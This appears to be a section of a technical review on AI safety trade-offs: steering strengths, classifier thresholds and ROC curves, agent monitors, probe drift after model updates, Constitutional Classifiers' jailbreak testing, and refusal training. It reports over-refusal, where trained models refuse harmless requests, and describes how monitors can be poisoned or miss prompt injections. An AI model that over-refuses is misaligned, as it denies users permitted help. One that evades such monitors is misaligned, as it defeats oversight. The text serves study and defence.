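To choose a coefficient for each steering method compared in their benchmark, *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths on each of 500 concepts, using two Gemma models. For each concept they drew ten instructions, picked the best strength on five and reported the score on the other five. A judge model rated how well an answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction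 scores zero.

Even at its best strength, the difference of averages described above scored only 0.24. The best steering method, which learns its vector by training, scored 0.54, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89. Choosing among 14 strengths on five instructions is noisy, which probably lowered the steering methods' scores somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such large gaps. The concepts are mostly topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the ranking may not hold for safety behaviours.

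Wu and colleagues also plotted results across the whole range of steering strengths. Stronger steering lowered the instruction score for every method, which they note agrees with earlier work, including a 2024 case study by the AI company Anthropic on using steering to reduce social bias. As strength increased, the concept score rose and then fell when they steered earlier layers, but mostly kept rising when they steered later ones. The trained vector gave the highest concept score of any steering method at every level of instruction-following, which is stronger evidence for it than the single best score.

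In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for unwanted effects of steering on behaviours other than the target. They applied five steering methods to three small models, aiming for more harmful answers, fewer hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) or less bias, and measured the changes across 17 datasets. They summarise the side effects as entanglement, which is the square root of the average squared change on the datasets outside the target. For example, changes of 3 and 4 points on two such datasets would give an entanglement of about 3.5. Improvements count as much as losses because both are unintended.

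Reasoning ability hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, worsened most. Some effects had no obvious connection to the target. For example, steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B choose left-leaning opinions more often and Llama-3.1-8B choose right-leaning ones more often.

By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by more than a small KL divergence. Without this filter, steering was at least as effective at reducing hallucination and eliciting harmful answers, but entanglement often more than doubled. Removing the filter therefore seems to move along the trade-off curve. Conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target, seems closer to improving the curve itself. For harmful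 answers, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement closer to the filtered level. It did poorly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled ordinary prompts too closely for the condition to separate them.

Siu and colleagues also rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement. Like Pinto's ratio, theirs uses only one setting per method, and a method that does very little can still score well. One method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in two of the models, although its effect on bias was small.

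Herbster and colleagues chose the setting that brought out the target trait most while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence, much like the two-step rule. They used steering to restore honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B after a system prompt had told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. Adding the same vector to every token worked, but small changes in the layer or coefficient sharply reduced the benefit. Scores on tests of knowledge and helpfulness also fell at the chosen setting, so the coherence requirement did not protect other abilities.

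Methods that steer only some tokens were more successful. One measures ρ, how far each token's activations lie along the steering direction, and compares it with m, the boundary between the good and bad examples. If ρ is below m, the method adds 2α(m − ρ) along that direction. Otherwise it leaves the token unchanged. At α = 1, this moves a token from the bad side to the same distance from the boundary on the good side. Because the method doesn't change tokens already on the good side, it preserved the model's abilities better and worked over a wider range of settings.

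The selective methods' advantage grew in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues had chosen all their coefficients using single answers. When they steered every token over ten turns of emotional support, coherence declined steadily and the model increasingly repeated its earlier sentences. With the selective methods, the model stayed coherent throughout.

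## What does moving a classifier's threshold change?

A classifier's threshold is as easy to change as a steering coefficient, and its curve is simpler because the threshold only determines which of the classifier's existing scores lead to a flag. Lowering it can only add flags, so neither the share of harmful requests flagged nor the share of harmless ones can fall. Developers still have to decide how many harmless requests they will block to stop one more harmful one, and that decision depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

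### From a score to a block

The system blocks a request or answer when its score s is at least the threshold τ. Filters built from language models often give only a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", which amounts to one fixed threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from the probability the model assigned to the first token of its verdict, so that researchers can vary the threshold.

Some filters score an answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that gives a new score after every token and cuts the answer off once a score passes the threshold. A long harmless answer therefore has more chances to trigger a block than a short one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version trained on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word is less likely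 to end an answer.

Suppose a classifier scores three harmful requests at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags two of the three harmful requests and no harmless ones. If the threshold drops to 0.4, the classifier flags all three harmful requests and one of the four harmless ones. The share of harmful requests flagged is the true positive rate, and the share of harmless requests flagged is the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the trade-off curve for a classifier.

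The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. In the example, this is true for 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

### Ability to discriminate and readiness to flag

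Moving a safety classifier's threshold changes its operating point on the ROC curve. The curve is determined by how well the classifier can tell harmful from harmless. Signal detection theory makes the same distinction between how well a detector can tell signal from noise and how readily it reports a signal.

In the simplest version, harmless requests have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful requests have the same distribution shifted up by an amount d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Then

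false positive rate = 1 − Φ(τ)

true positive rate = 1 − Φ(τ − d′)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives the true positive rate for three values of d′ at three thresholds.

| d′ | AUC | τ = 1.28 (10% false positives) | τ = 2.33 (1%) | τ = 3.09 (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 76% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 96% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99.7% | 95% | 82% |

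Changing the threshold moves a classifier along its row. Only a better classifier, or an easier task, moves it to a lower row.

Under these assumptions, one operating point is enough to calculate d′. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, at its single built-in setting. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations with 9% false positives, a d′ of 2.4. On AgentDojo, a test suite of malicious instructions hidden in the data that AI agents read, it flagged 54% with 10% false positives, a d′ of 1.4. The false-positive rates were almost the same, but the classifier was much worse at recognising the hidden instructions. A classifier can therefore have different ROC curves for different kinds of harm, and a published curve may not apply to the harm a developer is worried about.

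### A million requests, 100 of them harmful

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter can run at either of two settings, both close to the d′ = 4 curve.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 85% | 0.1% | 85 | about 1,000 | 7.8% |

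At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier blocks about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one catches 10 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 900 for each additional harmful request caught. That may be worthwhile if the classifier is meant to stop people getting help with a nerve agent, but hardly if it is meant to stop rude poems.

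The share of flags that are right also determines what a developer can do with them. If one flag in 13 is right, staff could review every flag by hand. If fewer than one in 100 are right, staff would spend nearly all their time reviewing innocent users.

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic, which makes alerts look more reliable. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for misbehaving AI agents on a set in which 8.1% of cases were bad. The best monitor caught 95.4% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones, so about 60% of its alerts were right. If one case in 10,000 were bad, only about one alert in 590 would be right at the same rates. A simpler monitor caught 86% of the bad cases but wrongly flagged 78% of the good ones. Only 8.9% of its alerts were right, barely more than the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

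### Why the area under the curve can mislead

When harm is rare, only the far left of the ROC curve is usable, and that part hardly affects AUC. False positive rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. In the signal detection table, going from d′ = 3 to d′ = 4 adds only 0.015 to AUC but raises the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate from 46% to 82%.

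A classifier with a higher AUC can also catch fewer harmful requests at a low false positive rate. Suppose classifier A scores half of all harmful requests above every harmless one, but scores the other half no differently from harmless requests. Its AUC is 0.75. Classifier B follows the normal model with an AUC of 0.90. At 0.1% false positives, A catches 50% of harmful requests and B catches 10%. B overtakes A only when the false positive rate reaches about 4%.

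*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known case for reporting performance at low false-positive rates. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly judged these attacks by average accuracy or AUC. Carlini and colleagues objected that an attacker who can confidently identify a few people has breached their privacy, while one who does slightly better than chance on everybody has learned almost nothing.

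They demonstrated this with a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's loss on a record is low. On an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified no members. Its accuracy came from identifying records that had not been in the training data.

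The ranking of attacks changed too: one earlier attack with 59.5% accuracy failed completely at low false positive rates, where another with 53.5% accuracy did better. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low end, and optionally reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate such as 0.1%. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes a focus on low false positive rates as the convention in recent work on these attacks, and also reports the area under only that part of the curve.

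Attackers and operators of safety filters both need the left end of the curve, but for slightly different reasons. An attacker wants to be sure about individual records, whereas a filter's operator has to limit the burden on a very large number of harmless users.

### Aiming for 1% and missing

A threshold chosen to give a certain false positive rate on one set of examples can give quite a different rate on another, so fixing the rate may not make comparisons fair. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested monitors on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Some monitors were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and others were separate language models that read the text. For each monitor, the team chose thresholds that should flag 1% or 5% of harmless answers, then measured how it performed on the test set.

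| Monitor | AUC | Aiming for 1%: harmful caught | Aiming for 1%: harmless flagged | Aiming for 5%: harmful caught | Aiming for 5%: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 96.8% | 5.6% |

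With the 1% target, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned text monitor both caught 92.8% of harmful answers, but the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless answers and the text monitor flagged 0.2%. A paper that reported only the target and the true positive rate would omit this 34-fold difference. Even with the looser 5% target, the text monitor caught more harmful answers and flagged fewer harmless ones than the probe did with the 1% target.

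At the 5% target, the mean probe caught more harmful answers than any other monitor in the table, but only because it flagged 19% of harmless ones. Guan and colleagues therefore advise reading each true positive rate alongside the corresponding false positive rate.

The ranking changed when the monitors had to flag harmful answers while the model was still writing them. The rolling probe then caught 91.3% of harmful answers and interrupted 1.7% of harmless ones, while the fine-tuned text monitor caught 57.5% and interrupted 16.3%. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% but interrupted 5.8% of harmless answers. It also needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the probe, which reuses activations that the model produces anyway.

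A threshold can miss its target by much more when the harmless requests change. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public filter for email agents. It flags replies that closely resemble the stored emails an agent has read, since a malicious instruction may spread by getting agents to copy it. Xiao set the threshold so that the filter flagged none of 192 legitimate replies, then tried 192 more based on new request templates and record formats. The filter flagged 15 of these (7.8%) when one model wrote the replies and 69 (35.9%) when another did. The stricter threshold also caught only one of 19 harmful outputs, down from 11.

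DonkeyRail had an AUC of 0.998 on its original test set. When Xiao compared legitimate replies with outputs that actually passed an instruction on to later agents, the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing. Many legitimate replies quoted an email because the user had asked for a quotation, and no threshold on a measure of copying can separate these replies from malicious copies.

### A false positive rate of 0.500 that was really 0.015

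Xiao's audit also found an error in how DonkeyRail's published rates were calculated. For one of its classifiers, the reported false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.500036. By direct count, the classifier flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, a rate of 0.015.

When no item scored exactly 0.5, the published code interpolated between the nearest points on the ROC curve instead of applying the threshold to the scores. The classifier was a decision stump, which splits the data once and so can give only two scores. With the threshold at the high score, the false positive rate is 0.015. With the threshold at the low score, the classifier flags everything, so the rate is 1. Interpolating about halfway between these points gives roughly 0.5, but any threshold between the two scores flags the same items as a threshold at the high score, so the true rate is still 0.015.

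All 21 published operating points came from this calculation, and direct counting changed the false positive rate for 19 of them. The error was sometimes small. For the classifier Xiao used in the email tests, the reported rate was 2.2% and the true rate was 1.9%. The mistake did not affect AUC, which doesn't depend on any particular threshold, so checking the AUC would not have revealed it.

### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

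A probe's operating point can also move while its threshold stays fixed, because the probe reads the activations of the model it protects, and developers sometimes replace that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on one version of an open model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the next version. They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates.

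The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its starting value in seven. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before.

The largest rise came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. AUC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911, so the probe's operating point had moved a long way along nearly the same curve. If scores are normally distributed, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations is enough to turn a 1% false positive rate into 15%.

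A later Mistral update moved the scores the other way. The probe's true positive rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous because users don't complain about harmful requests that get through.

Eight of the ten large rises were in the first group of nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-trained version. The second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, had the other two. Shire and Kim warn that the two groups also differed in how they formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

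One safety intervention can disturb another in this way. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same base model for 25 steps on either a general instruction dataset or a safety dataset. In the worst-affected layer, the false positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the instruction training and 21 times its target after the safety training. A developer who adds safety training may therefore have to reset the threshold of any probe that reads the model.

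To restore the target false positive rate after a model update, developers can rescore a saved set of harmless prompts with the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The true positive rate may not recover, however. In the worst Mistral case, it ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%.

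The stored prompts need protection, however. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set can push the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. When Shire and Kim tried this, the reset probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

They also tested ways to detect the problem without new labels. A check based on the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores caught 92% of cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and passed 90% of the others. A rule based on a drop in AUC caught 2%.

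### What Anthropic has published about its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented filters in commercial use. The company trains them on examples that language models write from a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

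Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype whose design and thresholds put robustness first. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the result shows how well a filter can resist jailbreaks at a setting too strict for practical use.

For the next version, the team tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits on false positives:

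- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations;
- at most 5% on single questions from WildChat;
- an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

At that setting, the system blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The refusal rate on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

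Refusals fell from 44% to 0.38% partly because of better methods and partly because the newer classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to the prototype's full range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. That is still far below 44%, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded, so the trade-off itself improved. However, the attacks had been designed against the prototype, and might have worked better if designed against the new version.

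*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later systems. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic | Added computation (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
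| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes coded language easier to spot. To compare it with the last-generation system, Cunningham and colleagues matched the two by setting their thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On real traffic, however, the older system refused nearly twice as much as the newer one.

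The cascade and the production system each have two thresholds. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. In the production system, the first classifier is a probe that passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The system refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on. A false positive at the first stage takes some extra computation but doesn't bother the user, so developers can set that threshold low enough to miss very little.

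The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on very few successful attacks. If the production system were no more robust than the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would still reveal at most one vulnerability about half the time. The production system also refused slightly more than the cascade, so on these figures neither system is better on every measure.

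Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary for general readers, gives the refusal rate as 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The new design may not account for most of that drop. The last-generation system in the table uses the old two-classifier design, and with its threshold set for 0.1% refusals on WildChat, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The production system's rate is about 32% lower than that. The 0.05% is also the share of all traffic flagged, so it includes any harmful requests the system caught. If 100 of the 500 flags per million requests were correct, the false positive rate would be about 0.04%.

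An average refusal rate over all traffic does not show whose requests are refused. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

Scientists ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. In July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking work that could also be used to cause harm, such as virology and toxicology.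 The cut could have come from a higher threshold, a narrower list of forbidden topics or a more accurate classifier. To tell these apart, we would need to know the share of harmful biology requests the classifier caught before and after the change.

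## What does more refusal training buy, and what does it cost?

More refusal training may make the model more likely to refuse, better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or both, because it changes the model itself, while moving a threshold does not.

For refusal training, developers usually collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to make those refusals more likely. They normally mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals can soon refuse almost everything, as some of the Arabic-capable models did within ten steps.

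### No single measure of the amount

The settings of refusal training also interact. For example, the downsides of extra epochs (passes through the data) depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights.

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests disguised in forms such as fiction and role play, and on harmless requests written in the same forms. At a learning rate of 0.00004, training for three epochs instead of one raised refusals of rewritten harmful requests by 7 percentage points and refusals of harmless but sensitive ones by 9. At 0.00006, the same two extra epochs raised refusals of the harmful requests by 6 points and of the harmless ones by 17.

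Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. The team held the number of harmful examples at 2,250 and varied the number of harmless ones. The model's refusal rate on the rewritten harmful requests rose from 41% with 562 harmless examples to 64% with 3,500, then fell to 48% with 4,500. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### An early curve and a hidden cost

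*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), Meta's report on its open models of that name, includes an early curve of model scores against the amount of safety data. The researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and tested six amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 examples. Safety scores improved as the amount increased, while the average helpfulness score stayed level.

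Although the average stayed level, false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on a small set of harmless prompts that looked risky. On ordinary prompts, they stayed rare, at about 0.05% with all the safety data.

Researchers now usually test for over-refusal with prompts of this kind. The best-known set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A refusal rate on XSTest is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic, because its prompts are deliberately difficult. Rates from different papers are also hard to compare, since some judges count a helpful answer with a warning attached as a refusal and others don't.

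### Training a model to refuse political persuasion

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to answer factual questions about politics but refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion. They instructed the model to refuse about 40,000 such requests, kept the refusals, and trained the model on them without the instruction. They then measured how often the model refused new political requests, how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests about other subjects from three public datasets, and how often it refused XSTest's safe prompts.

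| Version of Qwen3-8B | Political requests refused | Unsafe answers elsewhere | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only, epoch 4 | 84.8% | 0.1% | 74.0% |
| Refusals only, epoch 12 | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and harmless examples, epoch 12 | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

A report that gave only the unsafe-answer rate at epoch 4 would have shown a fall of more than 99% after training on a single subject. The model would also have looked far safer than one trained with ThinkSafe, a similar recipe that uses harmful requests of every kind and whose published results average 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three benchmarks. But the political model had mostly learned to refuse anything that looked alarming. It refused 185 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (74%), while ThinkSafe's model refused 1.2%.

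The last row adds about 5,000 harmless requests, with answers the model wrote itself. On these, López-Ávila and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, much like the selective penalty in the medical-advice experiment. Compared with training on refusals alone at epoch 12, the model's refusal rate was 8 points lower on political requests and 67 points lower on safe XSTest prompts. That is a far better trade-off for the intended purpose, but most of the improvement on harmful requests about other subjects disappeared. Whether the extra data shifted the curve or only moved the model along it therefore depends on which benefit we plot. The team also generated the refusals differently in the two rows, so the harmless examples may not explain the whole difference.

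When the team replaced harmless answers from an outside dataset with the model's own, XSTest refusals at epoch 4 fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, while unsafe answers rose modestly.

In several runs, training for more epochs weakened the intervention, as later checkpoints refused fewer harmless requests and gave more unsafe answers. Repeating three of the recipes with a second random seed changed XSTest refusals by up to 8 points, which is small compared with a 72-point rise but larger than many published differences between methods.

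### Over-refusal on the trained subject

XSTest can miss over-refusal on the subject that the training targeted. López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 pairs of test prompts, each with a harmless and a harmful request on the same topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force acted maliciously.

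Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts of this type to the training data cut refusals on the harmless side from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals on the harmful side fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. In a similar comparison at epoch 12, harmless-side refusals fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2%, so measuring over-refusal only with XSTest would have shown no benefit.

### A margin with its best value in the middle

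*Refusing Intent, Not Form* varied the margin in its training objective and found that over-refusal fell and then rose as the margin grew. At the first word of each answer, the objective compares the model's raw score for words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with its score for words that open a helpful answer, such as "Sure". Training pushes the refusal words ahead by at least the margin when the request is harmful, and pushes the answering words ahead by the same amount when it is harmless. A larger margin therefore requires a larger gap in both directions, and there's no obvious reason why it should raise refusals overall.

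| Margin | Rewritten harmful requests refused | Plain harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.1% | 66.4% | 25.7% |
| 2.5 | 48.0% | 67.7% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 46.7% | 63.4% | 17.4% |
| 7.5 | 49.6% | 69.3% | 49.4% |
| 10 | 45.8% | 74.3% | 61.3% |

On rewritten requests, a margin of 5 is clearly the best choice, because refusals of harmful requests vary by less than 4 points across the sweep, while refusals of harmless ones vary by 44. But each margin that refuses more plain harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones, so on plain requests a margin of 5 is just the most lenient of the four settings.

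The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. About 17 of the 25 points gained on rewritten requests at a margin of 5 come from requests written in a simple cipher, where refusals rose from 10% to 97%. Those figures come from a Qwen judge. GPT-4o counted 98% of the untrained model's answers to the cipher requests as refusals. With GPT-4o as judge, refusals of rewritten requests rose from 48.2% to 59.4%, refusals of plain harmful requests hardly changed, and over-refusal fell from 23.2% to 16.6%. The trade-off still improved, but the safety gain was less than half as large.

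The over-refusal figures come from OR-Bench's hard subset of 1,319 harmless but sensitive prompts. On XSTest, the same model's refusals of safe prompts rose from 10.7% to 16.3%. A Llama model showed the opposite pattern, with refusals rising from 30.9% to 38.9% on OR-Bench and falling from 14.4% to 12.9% on XSTest.

### From 256 refusals to 2,048

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the number of refusal examples and their wording together. A typical training refusal has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim trained four base models on the statement alone, the explanation alone, or both, with 1,024 ordinary examples mixed in. The table gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each model refused, using prompts from XSTest and a similar set called OKTest.

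| Model | Statement only: 256 → 2,048 examples | Both: 256 → 2,048 | Explanation only: 256 → 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% → 82% | 60% → 66% | 35% → 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% → 57% | 48% → 52% | 24% → 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% → 61% | 52% → 57% | 32% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% → 81% | 53% → 63% | 29% → 44% |

Explanations alone caused the fewest false refusals in every model and at every size tested, including 512 and 1,024 examples. In three of the four models, a stock refusal alone caused fewer false refusals than a stock refusal with an explanation at 256 examples, but more at 2,048. The differences were small in Mistral and Gemma, but in Llama the stock refusal alone went from 6 points better to 16 points worse. Someone who tested only 256 examples would conclude that adding an explanation to a stock refusal makes over-refusal worse.

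With little data, training on explanations alone left the models slightly less safe than training on the other formats. With 512 examples, they complied with up to 12% of requests in one set of malicious instructions, against at most 6% for the other formats. With 2,048 examples, the rate was 4% or less, within one percentage point of the combined format. The extra explanations cut Llama's compliance on this set from 6% to zero without raising false refusals, but in the other models false refusals rose.

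Kim and Kim also tested why stock statements increase false refusals. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation raised Llama's false refusals from 35% to 55%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using fifteen different refusal statements instead of uniform ones lowered the rate for the combined format from 60% to 45%. When they added the statement only to training examples that contained the word "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions with that word, down from 88%. The model seems to easily associate a fixed opening with alarming words, so it learns less about what the request means.

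Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared datasets at equal and at full size. They scored each by the harmonic mean of the percentage of harmful requests handled safely and the percentage of harmless requests answered. With 2,400 examples each and Qwen3.5-9B as the base model, the datasets scored similarly, with two versions of TRIDENT at 77.3 and 76.9 and WildJailbreak at 76.6. With all their data, the TRIDENT versions fell to 75.8 and 74.0, and WildJailbreak rose to 79.7. TRIDENT contains only harmful requests, so more of it increased both safety and over-refusal. WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that resemble attacks, but it needed 262,000 examples to reach its higher score. Li and colleagues' own set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmless requests that look harmful, scored 87.1.

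### Harmless requests that look harmful

To choose that mixture, Li and colleagues first trained a Llama model on harmful requests alone. Increasing the number of examples from 600 to 1,800 cut unsafe answers from 2.75% to 0.70%, with most of the drop in the first 1,000, while over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13%. They then added borderline examples, which pair harmless requests that look harmful with careful answers. Adding 1,200 of these to 1,200 harmful examples reduced over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4% but raised unsafe answers from 0.85% to 1.10%, or from 17 to 22 in 2,000.

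These curves make the cost look smaller than it is, because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data. On five public benchmarks, the model trained on the final mixture refused 27.7% of harmless requests on average. With the total held at 2,400 examples, the public benchmarks give three points on a trade-off curve:

| Training examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
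|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half harmful, half borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| All borderline | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The mixture lowers safety by 2 points and over-refusal by 29. Using borderline examples alone would lower safety by another 23 points and over-refusal by only another 10.

An earlier experiment suggested that far fewer borderline examples might be enough. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes training Llama 3 70B to break off a harmful answer at any point, not only refuse at the start. Six attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety training, but the model refused 64.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 18.8%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered these refusals to 18.0% and raised attack success to 13.2%, so the final model still beat ordinary safety training on both measures.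 However, the team tested over-refusal on the remaining XSTest prompts, so the model may have learned the style of that collection more than the general distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Safe completions in place of refusals

OpenAI changed what the training rewards. Under its earlier method, the model learned to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead reward the answer itself with

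r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal earns little, while a refusal that offers safe alternatives can earn a good deal.

One experiment compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both had the same amount of safety training and the same other data. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%, with ties in the rest. On 620 prompts related to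 biological risks, automatic graders found the two equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

This is better evidence than OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, because those two models differ in much more than safety training. But some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how helpfulness was defined. The automatic graders gave a bare refusal the lowest mark, and the largest gain, of more than a point, was on malicious prompts, where the new model explains and redirects instead of just declining.

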